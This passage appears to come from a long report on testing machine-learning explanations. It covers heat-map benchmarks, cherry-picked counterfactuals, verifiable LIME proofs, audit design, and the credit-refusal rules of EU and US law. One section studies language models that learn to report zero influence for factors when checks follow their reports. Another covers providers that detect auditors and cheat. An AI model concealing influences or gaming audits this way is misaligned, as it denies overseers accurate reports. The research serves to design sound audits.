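Language models are another substitute for people, and Mayne and colleagues used them as observers in their forward simulation tests. Sokol and Vogt doubt that simulated users can produce meaningful results, because the effect of an explanation depends so much on who reads it and in what situation. At the least, if explanations improve a language model's predictions, researchers need to confirm the gain with people before treating it as a gain in human understanding.

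### Helpful but false

False explanations can also improve people's decisions, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the misleading highlights. The nurses in the invented example improved overall only because they accepted more advice from a system that was usually right, so false explanations could have helped them too. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people follow an AI more, whether or not it was right. Sokol and Vogt cite a 1978 experiment in which people at a copying machine were asked to let someone go first. Many agreed to a small request when the reason given was empty, such as needing to make copies.

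Even people who predict well may misunderstand the pattern. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heat maps, 12 described the right pattern, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported none. Some may have struggled to put the pattern into words, but others may have learned to use the heat map without understanding the pattern.

Users can do badly even when an explanation is correct, as many people did with fully correct heat maps. A poor result is therefore not enough to show that the explanation is wrong, since it may also come from the presentation, the difficulty of the task or a lack of training.

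### Radiologists' markings as the right answer

Researchers can also test explanations without observing users, by asking experts to mark the right answer in advance. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) did this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* for ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a lung lesion. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and the researchers compared their outlines with heat maps from seven explanation methods. To see how far experts disagree with each other, the researchers also compared the first two radiologists' outlines with those of a separate group of radiologists.

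Grad-CAM was the best method. On average, its heat maps overlapped the reference outlines 26.6% less than the second group of radiologists' outlines did, and the maps' brightest point fell inside the reference outlines 29.4% less often. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76.2% lower. But for collapsed lung tissue and fluid-filled lung tissue, the heat maps matched the reference outlines better than the second group did.

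A poor match also has more than one possible cause. The model was excellent at recognising support devices, such as tubes, but its heat maps located them badly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know whether the model or the explanation method was at fault. A faithful heat map will get a bad score if the model recognises a disease by something outside the radiologists' outline, as the wolf classifier recognised wolves by the snow.

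An unfaithful heat map can also score well against experts' markings. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, turned heat maps into boxes and then moved the boxes to positions unrelated to the map, such as the centre of the image. For enlarged hearts, a box in a fixed position got a perfect score, because the heart is always in roughly the same place. On the X-rays from the earlier study, two standard methods beat the moved boxes on only two of eight findings, while individual radiologists did so on four to seven. Qiu's own method often overlapped better with the experts' markings than the standard methods did. But when Qiu covered parts of the images to see which ones affected the model's output, that method was the least faithful of the three.

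The result also depends on what the experts provide. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) compared heat maps with records of where five radiologists looked. After a correction for the general tendency to look at the centre, the heat maps could resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's gaze did.

Hospitals may care less about these comparisons than about whether a strange heat map is a sign of a wrong result. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, using two models, each of which made 303,768 decisions on X-rays from the United States and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each heat map concentrated on the heart and lungs, and checked whether this separated correct alarms from false ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance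 and 1 is perfect, the heat maps scored 0.484 and 0.524 for the two models at the hospital that supplied the training data, while the models' confidence scored 0.646 and 0.660. Adding the heat maps to a confidence-based detector never raised its score by more than 0.011 at any site, and in Vietnam it made the detector for one model worse.

This is a crude measure of how plausible a heat map looks, and a radiologist might notice subtler problems. Still, it is good evidence against treating a map that highlights the chest as a sign that the diagnosis is right.

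### Testing the parts separately

When a nurse makes a bad decision after seeing an explanation, the fault may lie in the model, the explanation method, the chart that displays the method's result, or her exchange with the system, which may take several rounds. Sokol and Vogt propose testing these parts separately, which makes the fault easier to find.

A tester can check each step of an explanation method such as LIME. If LIME divides an X-ray into patches much larger than a lesion, no improvement to the later steps will let it pick out the lesion.

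A display can mislead people even when the explanation it shows is correct. Sokol and Vogt describe findings that diagrams of decision trees led people to choose the top feature as the most important, though it may not be. An algorithmic test would not detect this problem, but a small user study could.

The proposal could also save work, because a developer with a new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation, or with a new chart, would test only that part. Researchers could collect tested parts in a library and reserve expensive user studies for questions that only people can answer.

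However, the parts affect each other. Baer and colleagues used the same style of heat map throughout, and it helped many people when it was fully correct but hardly anyone when it was 70% correct. A developer who tested the display only with perfect explanations would overestimate how well it works with an imperfect method. Sokol and Vogt would also let new counterfactual methods skip user studies because researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly with people. That fits badly with their warning that results from one setting often do not carry over to another. Their plan does include testing the complete system in its intended setting, which is the most necessary test.

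### Foundations before new methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues blame the lack of good tests on the field's priorities. In a position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, they argue that researchers should spend less effort on new explanation methods and more on working out what explanations are for and how to evaluate them. Haufe and colleagues made a similar complaint, but Moshkovitz and colleagues support theirs with two surveys.

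For the first, a language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 papers. About 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability.

The second survey asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About 53% had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. To check correctness, 44% compared explanations with expert knowledge, 35% used a quantitative metric and 12% ran a user study. Almost a quarter did not check, and some of these assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Even so, about three-quarters said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly.

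The paper turns its recommendations into a checklist for future work:

1. Does the paper define precisely what its explanations should achieve, and for whom?
2. Could an experiment refute its claims?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that suits the stated purpose?
4. Does it describe a concrete use?
5. Does it test the method with people in the intended setting or, if that is impossible, with a metric that researchers have validated for the task?

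Under the fifth question, automatic scores would be acceptable only after someone has shown that they predict how well people perform a particular task. Baer and colleagues checked this for one measure of correctness and found that it only partly predicted people's performance.

One objection is that foundations can grow out of practical work, as in deep learning, where useful methods came before the theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, the accuracy of predictions, and that explanation research has none. This is a strong reply, but it does not show that definitions must come first. Adebayo and colleagues developed the test with random weights by examining existing saliency methods, and the dispute that followed clarified what such a test can measure. Another objection is that quick methods help practitioners now. Moshkovitz and colleagues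 reply that foundations will help more in the long run, but there is little evidence for this prediction.

The surveys are also weaker than the argument needs. The researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers and agreed with 88% of them. An error rate of 12% is as large as the share of papers with user studies, although whether a paper has a user study is probably easier to answer than most of the questions. About half of the 617 papers were mainly about models designed to be interpretable, while the paper criticizes methods that explain a finished model. In the second survey, 71% of the respondents worked at universities, so it provides little evidence about banks or hospitals. The paper also claims that practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has proved their relevance, but the survey had no question about this.

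The checklist is still useful to reviewers, who could apply its questions to any new method. But it sets no minimum standard for the answers, so a paper could satisfy the fifth question with a study of two or three people.

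## Auditing a provider that produces its own explanations

Tests of explanations work best when the people who produce an explanation want it to be right. A bank that has refused a loan may not want this, because the applicant might use the explanation to argue that the bank discriminated. The bank benefits most from an explanation that nobody can contest. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls this an adversarial context. A company that develops skin-cancer software with the doctors who will use it is in a cooperative context, because both sides want the most informative explanation they can get.

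Repeated dealings can also keep a provider honest, since a doctor who catches one false explanation will trust the next one less. This incentive is weaker in lending, where an applicant may deal with the bank only once.

### How much choice the provider has

A bank can mislead an applicant without inventing anything, because explanation methods often disagree and it can pick the most convenient result. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

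Nearly all the interviewees accepted that the scores would differ, because LIME and SHAP measure different quantities. They objected when two methods gave different top features, ranked the top features differently, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. One interviewee described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

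Krishna and colleagues turned these objections into six measures. One, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Another, rank agreement, counts only the shared features that are in the same position. Suppose one explanation of a refusal ranks debt, income and age highest, in that order, and another ranks income, debt and postcode highest. Their feature agreement is 2/3, but their rank agreement is 0.

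They then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large segments of the image.

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. If these people, who had no reason to mislead anyone, lack a principled way to choose, an applicant will find it hard to show that a bank chose badly.

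Bordt and colleagues argue that more mature methods would not fully solve the problem. How much each feature contributed to a complicated model's prediction has no single true answer, because the question has several reasonable mathematical meanings. When they applied four methods to the same prediction about the same person, SHAP gave a large score to the first of the 12 features, while another method gave its largest score to the ninth. A provider can also influence the result through the method's settings, the people it uses for comparison and the exact shape of the model, and it can manipulate explanations deliberately.

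Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations cannot serve their legal purpose in adversarial contexts. In their view, a test can at best show that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and an examiner with enough access to learn more should test the decisions directly. Removing all of the provider's discretion would require banning models that people cannot interpret.

This argument is strong for feature attributions but weaker for counterfactuals, because anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual. A bank can still choose which true counterfactual to give, so the first safeguard is to limit that choice.

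### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define the problem formally. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the models the provider considered and $\mathcal{A}$ the explanation methods, with each random seed counted separately. (A seed is the number that starts a random search, so repeating the search with the same seed gives the same result.) The candidate explanations for a person $x$ are

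$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \{A_f(x) : f \in \mathcal{F},\ A \in \mathcal{A}\}$$

where $A_f(x)$ is the counterfactual that method $A$ finds for model $f$. A rule ranks the candidates, for example by how few features they change. An explanation is cherry-picked if the provider reports it although another candidate ranks higher.

In their example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Each of the following changes would have led to approval:

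| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance from applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the lender's rule is to change as few features as possible, it should report candidate 1, which would reveal that gender affects the decision. Reporting candidate 3 instead would be cherry-picking. But the lender could look at the list first and then claim its rule was to minimise distance, which is also a standard rule and selects candidate 3. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of selective disclosure omittance.

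The definition of cherry-picking assumes that the provider fixed a sound rule for choosing explanations before seeing the candidates. Under it, a lender whose rule had always excluded explanations that change the applicant's gender would not be cherry-picking, although its explanations would hide just as much as cherry-picked ones.

### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

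| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can check | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedural access | The stated models, methods, seeds and ranking rule | Whether each explanation ranks first under the stated rule | Alternatives that the provider tried and did not disclose |
| Partial procedural access | Some of these, for example the code without the seeds | Whether the procedure could have produced the explanation | Whether the provider selected it from many runs |
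| Explanations only | The explanations that people received | Whether they contradict a claim about the model | Almost everything else |

One test of full access used census data and DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals. For each person, the simulated provider ran DiCE with ten seeds and avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to minimise distance, the auditor could rerun the code and see that closer candidates existed. When the provider claimed to change as few features as possible, the auditor found no discrepancies for the first ten people, because the candidates often tied, but found them for eight of the first 100.

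The chance of exposing a provider therefore depends heavily on how many cases the auditor checks. If 8% of cases would expose the provider, a random sample of ten misses all of them 43% of the time. The auditor needs about 36 cases for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

With partial access, ordinary randomness can hide the selection. Hinns and colleagues varied the random seeds of the model and the search, and compared 100 pairs of runs, each with one run under the ban on sensitive features and one without it. In 25 pairs, the explanations that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average, so they looked better by a standard measure of quality. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, and excluding some features can lead it to a simpler one.

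Applicants or journalists who pool the explanations they have received can rarely prove anything. One exception is when a provider claims to use a simple model, such as a linear model that just adds up income and gender. In that model, income has the same effect for women and men. If the explanations imply that a high income helps women but hurts men, the provider's claim must be false.

These experiments cover one dataset, one type of model and one family of search methods, so the percentages may not carry over to other cases. In every audit, though, rerunning the declared procedure shows that it can produce the reported explanation, but it can't rule out that the provider also tried something else.

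Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the provider's choices beforehand. Providers should disclose every setting and seed, and give the search length in steps, since a time limit gives different results on different computers. A regulator could prescribe the seeds or require results from several of them. In a field such as banking, shared standards could fix the ranking rule and the counterfactual methods.

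An auditor who can query the model can also test it more directly by resubmitting an application with the gender changed, alone and together with small changes in income, to see whether the decision changes. This supports Bordt and colleagues' advice to test decisions directly, but such tests find only the kinds of dependence that the auditor thinks to look for.

### Proving which model and procedure the bank used

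A declared procedure gives an auditor little assurance if the bank can secretly run another one. The auditor could rule this out by inspecting the model, but banks usually keep their models confidential. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it.

In a classic illustration, someone tries to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are not identical, as the friend believes. The friend hides the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. A person who sees the colours can always tell whether the balls were swapped, while a person who is bluffing has to guess and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. Repeated correct answers therefore convince the friend that the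 balls differ, without revealing which one is red.

ExpProof uses mathematics to do something similar for a loan decision and its LIME explanation:

1. The bank publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string does not reveal the weights, but the bank cannot later produce different weights that match it. The bank also fixes LIME's settings and commits to a secret random number.
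2. The customer submits an application and a random number of their own.
3. The two numbers together determine the altered applications on which LIME tests the model, so neither side can choose them.
4. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that it computed both with the committed model and settings.
5. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment.

The third step stops the bank from trying many seeds and keeping the best result, which was one of the main problems with cherry-picked counterfactuals.

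Such proofs are slow to produce, so Yadav and colleagues avoided repeating all of LIME's work inside the proof. For example, LIME searches for the simple model that best fits its data. The proof only has to show that the simple model the bank found is close enough to the best one, which takes less computation than repeating the search.

On neural networks, producing a proof for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The proof was at most about 13 kilobytes. For a version of LIME that first finds the nearest point where the decision changes, producing the proof took 4.85 minutes and checking it took 0.30 seconds.

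These networks were small, with two layers of 16 units each, and LIME used only 300 altered applications per explanation. The proof has to cover the model's prediction for each one, so larger models would take longer. Rounding the weights to make the proofs possible also lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The proof times are acceptable for a loan decision with a small model, but they are little help in estimating how long proofs would take for large language models.

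Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof cannot help if the provider corrupted the model before committing to it. Preventing that would require another proof showing how the provider trained the model. A valid ExpProof proof shows only that the provider ran LIME correctly. If LIME gives importance to a suppressor variable, the customer receives a misleading explanation with a valid proof. The provider can also try several settings before committing to one, unless a regulator prescribes them.

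### Choosing what to check

Every check takes time or queries, so an auditor must choose which parts of an explanation to check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, show that an obvious rule for choosing them rewards concealment.

In their set-up, a language model answers a question and reports how much each factor in the input influenced the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The true influence $\Delta_j$ of factor $j$ is the probability that replacing the factor changes the answer. The auditor makes $n$ replacements and records the share $\hat{D}_j$ that changed the answer. If the model reported $p_j$, it loses $(p_j - \hat{D}_j)^2$ points. The average loss is

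$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_j - \hat{D}_j)^2\bigr] = (p_j - \Delta_j)^2 + \frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}$$

The first term is the penalty for a wrong report, and a truthful model avoids it. The second comes from estimating the influence with only a few replacements, and even a truthful model has to pay it. If the auditor checks factor $j$ with probability $\sigma_j$, the model's expected score is

$$U = -\sum_j \sigma_j\left[(p_j - \Delta_j)^2 + \frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}\right]$$

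When the probability $\sigma_j$ of checking each factor is fixed and above zero, the model gets its best score by reporting truthfully. But an auditor with a small budget may prefer to check the factors that the model calls important, and set each $\sigma_j$ in proportion to $p_j$, the influence the model reports for that factor. The model can then avoid a check by reporting that a factor had no influence.

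Suppose there are two factors, each with a true influence of 0.5, and the auditor has a budget of one check, with three replacements per check. The noise term is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083. If the model reports the truth, the auditor checks each factor with probability one half, whether or not checks follow the report, and the expected score is −0.083. If the model reports 0 for both factors and checks follow the report, the auditor checks nothing and the score is 0. If the auditor instead checks each factor with probability one half regardless of the report, the expected score for reporting 0 is −(0.5² + 0.083) = −0.333. The model therefore scores better by reporting 0 than by reporting the truth only when checks follow the report.

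Zhang and colleagues also propose a compromise that reserves part of the budget for checks that ignore the report. In the example, reserving a share $\alpha$ gives silence a score of $-\alpha/3$, while the truth still scores −0.083:

| Share of checks that ignore the report | Truth | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.083 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.033 |
| 25% | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| 100% | −0.083 | −0.333 |

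The true explanation wins only when the share is above 25%. Zhang and colleagues found that 10% was enough in almost all of their test problems, but the example shows that 10% is not a safe default for an auditor. Making more replacements per check would reduce the noise and therefore the share needed.

The auditor could also check a random factor whenever the model reports that nothing mattered. That would fix the example, but if the input contains a third factor with no influence, the model could easily get around the check by reporting 0.01 for that factor and 0 for the others. The auditor would then check only the third factor, and the model's penalty would be 0.0001. Rewarding the model for each factor it reports doesn't work either, because the model would then gain by exaggerating the influence of factors that had none.

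### Tests of the audit rule

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. They first used the influences they had measured to calculate what a perfectly self-interested reporter would report. When the checks depended on the report, the reporter gave truthful values for 63.1% of factors and reported the other 36.9% as zero. With fixed checks it was always truthful, and with a 10% reserve it was truthful roughly 98% of the time.

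The small reserve probably worked so well because many factors either always or never changed the answer. The noise term is zero for such factors, so the provider loses nothing by reporting the truth, and even a few independent checks make truthful reporting the better choice.

Zhang and colleagues then let the real models choose from a menu of reports. When the menu showed the expected reward for each report, the models nearly always chose silence if checks followed the report and the truth otherwise, which mainly shows that they can pick the largest number from a list. When the models saw only a description of the rule, they adapted much less. Over repeated rounds with feedback, they concealed more when checks followed the report, as the theory predicts, but the researchers treat this only as evidence of a tendency.

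Current models therefore rarely work out the incentive for themselves, but a company's compliance department could. If a supervisor checks only the reasons a bank gives for its refusals, and the bank is penalized for wrong reasons but not for missing ones, the bank has a similar incentive to leave reasons out. The supervisor should also check some factors the bank did not mention.

Like other tests that replace one factor at a time, this check cannot detect the influence of two redundant factors, so it gives a perfect score to a report that neither factor mattered.

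### Treating the auditor like any other user

These safeguards fail if the provider recognises the auditor and behaves differently during the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in Meta's public advertisement library, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams without Meta having to screen all its advertisements.

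Research on this problem has focused on fairness audits of decisions. The auditor typically compares how often a model gives a favourable answer to two groups, such as men and women, and fails the provider if the gap is too large. A provider that knows the questions can pass by changing very few answers. In an audit of 400 people, half from each group, changing two answers can reduce the gap by one percentage point.

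*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the auditor collect cases with known right answers. The auditor then checks whether the provider's answers are fair and about as accurate as a good model's should be. A provider that changes answers to look fair will usually make more errors, which can reveal the manipulation.

The auditor has to keep these right answers secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider who knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. They assume that such answers exist, since otherwise the auditor could conclude that the provider was unfair without asking it anything. They also assume that an honest provider's model agrees well with the auditor's data, so that the auditor never accuses an honest provider. That assumption could fail if an honest provider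 has an unusual model.

The method works best on easy tasks. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits with up to 5,000 questions, using photographs of celebrities and American employment data. When the task was to tell whether a person was smiling, the unfairness a provider could hide fell to zero as the audit grew. Good models make few errors on this task, so extra errors stand out. In the other three cases, the provider could still hide some unfairness however many questions the auditor asked.

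Godinot and colleagues hide the auditor's questions from the provider. The provider and the auditor first agree on a large set of cases, and the provider commits to an answer for each one. The auditor then looks up a random sample of the answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading entries in someone else's database without revealing which ones. The provider therefore can't change only the answers that the auditor will see.

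The auditor also includes a few "canaries", cases for which it already knows the provider's normal answer, for example because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary user. If the provider has changed one of these answers, the auditor knows that it cheated. When the provider changes $m$ of $n$ answers, the probability of catching it with $k$ canaries is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

where $q$ is the probability that the provider does not recognise a canary. In simulations with 50 canaries, in which the provider tried to hide half of its unfairness, the probabilities were:

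| Data and groups compared | Provider knows the sample | Sample hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Reoffending, by gender | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The hate speech audit hardly worked because the gap was already small and one group made up only 8% of the cases, so changing a few answers was enough to hide the gap.

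These figures probably overstate how well the protocol works. Godinot and colleagues used a cautious formula to estimate how many answers a provider would change to be fairly sure of passing. In all seven of their tests, the formula led them to assume the provider would remove the whole gap between the groups, although removing half would satisfy the auditor's limit. A provider could probably pass with fewer changes, which would make the canaries less likely to detect it.

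The protocol also requires a regulator that can make the provider take part, and a set of cases that resembles real use. The cryptography is fast, with looking up an answer taking between about a millisecond and four seconds, depending on the size of the database.

Neither study tested explanations, but a provider could just as easily prepare careful explanations for an auditor and send its customers worse ones. A supervisor could adapt the protocol by making a bank commit to explanations for several thousand past refusals and then looking up a hidden sample. The letters customers already received could serve as canaries. The bank would have to fix its random seeds first, because a method that gives a different explanation on each run would make an honest bank look as if it had cheated.

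## Explaining a credit refusal to the applicant and the supervisor

Checks on a dishonest provider work only if somebody has the power to impose them. When a company refuses credit, data-protection authorities and courts have some of that power, because they can examine what the company told the applicant. Bank supervisors also have some, because they can examine how a bank builds and tests its models.

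### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to give CK "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to this information when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. The agency replied that, because of its trade secrets, it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

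In October 2019, an Austrian federal court ruled against the agency. The agency had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight in it. The court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the score was produced. The ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that the agency had done enough, so CK went back to court.

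The Vienna Administrative Court then found clear signs that the agency's information was false. The score CK had received showed very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert listed what the agency should disclose: CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

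### What the company has to explain

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. In February 2025, more than five years after the federal court's ruling, the Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She needs the explanation to use her other rights under the GDPR, which are to give her point of view, have a person review the decision, and contest it.

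The explanation must therefore be short and clear enough for her to understand which of her data the agency used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also understand how the agency used them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's list would have been useful to another expert, but the formula alone would not have satisfied the Court. A company also cannot excuse itself by saying that its model is complicated.

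The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as the bank's statement that it would have granted the loan at an income of £45,000. Several such statements may be true at once, and the Court did not specify which one the company must give.

The duty can fall on a credit agency even though another company makes the refusal. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA (2023), the Court had ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. (The EU AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation.)

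### Whether the applicant can test the explanation

The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to check whether the agency had based its decision on it. It warned that companies could otherwise give false information, making the right useless. The Court of Justice answered this question together with two others, and its answer includes no right to verify the explanation. The words "actually applied" mean that a false explanation breaks the law, but they don't help the applicant discover that it is false.

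CK can make two limited checks. Another part of the same article of the GDPR lets her see her own data, so that she can ask for corrections. She can also demand the credit profile behind the refusal and compare it with what the agency told her. The two apparently contradicted each other, and the Court held that the agency would have to explain the difference. But a company that gives a consistent but false explanation would pass both checks. If the agency had said that CK's age lowered her score when the real cause was her address, her file might not have shown it.

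The Court's ruling on trade secrets could help more. A company that wants to withhold information because it contains trade secrets or other people's data must hand it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't decide this in advance, so the Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

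An authority that receives the formula and the list of scores could recalculate CK's score and test the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court must independently check that the company's information is accurate, but the judgment requires them only to weigh the interests. The GDPR does allow data-protection authorities to demand any information they need for their work, so they can run such tests if they have the time and expertise.

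The EU Court of Justice later narrowed the right of access slightly. In March 2026 it ruled that a company may refuse a request made solely to seek compensation for a breach of the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access*. This should seldom affect refused applicants, who usually want to understand or contest the decision.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

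American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify the applicant of its decision, normally within 30 days of a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons, either with the notice or on request. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

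Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it considered, and it may not leave out a principal reason. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. But the lender doesn't have to describe how a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, even though it doesn't tell the applicant how long would have been enough. The kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested would be more useful to someone planning to apply again.

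The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons when a lender uses a points system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The largest shortfalls are the reasons. With invented numbers and a pass mark of 100, an applicant who scored 75 might look like this:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
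|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 50 | 10 | 62 | 22 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 30 | 5 | 33 | 8 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 22 | 12 | 17 | 7 |

If the letter gives two reasons, the first comparison produces time in the job and payment history, and the second produces payment history and existing debt. The commentary accepts both comparisons, but the first letter would lead the applicant to stay in her job and the second would lead her to pay off a loan.

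This is the same problem as the choice of baseline in removal tests. For a system that adds up points, the shortfalls are the SHAP values with the sign reversed, if SHAP uses the same comparison group. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so the lender must also choose a method for dividing up the score. The commentary accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of one of these two, but the applicant sees neither the model nor the averages, so can't check this.

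### Validation under the former American guidance

Bank supervisors examine the model behind the refusal letter to see whether errors in it could lead to losses or bad decisions, and they expect the bank to do most of the checking itself. For 15 years, the main American text on this was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), better known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

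Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which means that informed and objective people criticise a model and can get it changed. They need a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them and enough standing in the bank for managers to listen. Validators were generally not supposed to develop or use the model, or have a stake in its approval. Developers could do some of the testing if an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks. If validation revealed significant faults, the bank was to avoid using the model, or use it only under tight limits, until it had dealt with them.

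A full validation had three parts:

- Conceptual soundness: validators examine the model's design, data and choice of variables. They also change the inputs slightly to see whether the output moves as expected. For a credit model, they might raise an applicant's income by $1,000 and look for an implausibly large jump in the score.
- Ongoing monitoring: once the model is in use, the bank keeps checking its data and code and compares its results with other models or with credit bureau data. It also studies overrides, the cases in which staff reverse the model's decision. If the overrides usually turn out better than the model, the model probably needs revising.
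- Outcomes analysis: the bank compares predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 4% of a group of borrowers would default and 9% did, the bank has to find out why.

These three checks apply to the model and its predictions, so a bank could carry them all out well and still send applicants the wrong reasons. Changing the inputs comes closest to checking an explanation, because it could show whether the factors named in the letters influence the score.

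Validators may also lack access to a model that the bank bought. The vendor may keep the code, data or method secret, and the bank then has to rely more on changing the inputs and comparing the outputs with those of other models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter. Its rules treat an outside model as unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The paper also cites a 2024 British survey in which half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

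### What replaced it in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 text with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but dropped the call to review each model at least once a year and let the timing depend on the model. Validators still need enough independence to stay objective, but the agencies now judge validation on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure".

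The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it, although the agencies can still act against violations of law, or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.

It allows validators to use other assessments, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models", where examining a model's theoretical construction is impractical. A bank can therefore compare its neural network with a simpler model and never produce an explanation. If the bank does use SHAP, it gets no advice on how to tell whether the results are faithful.

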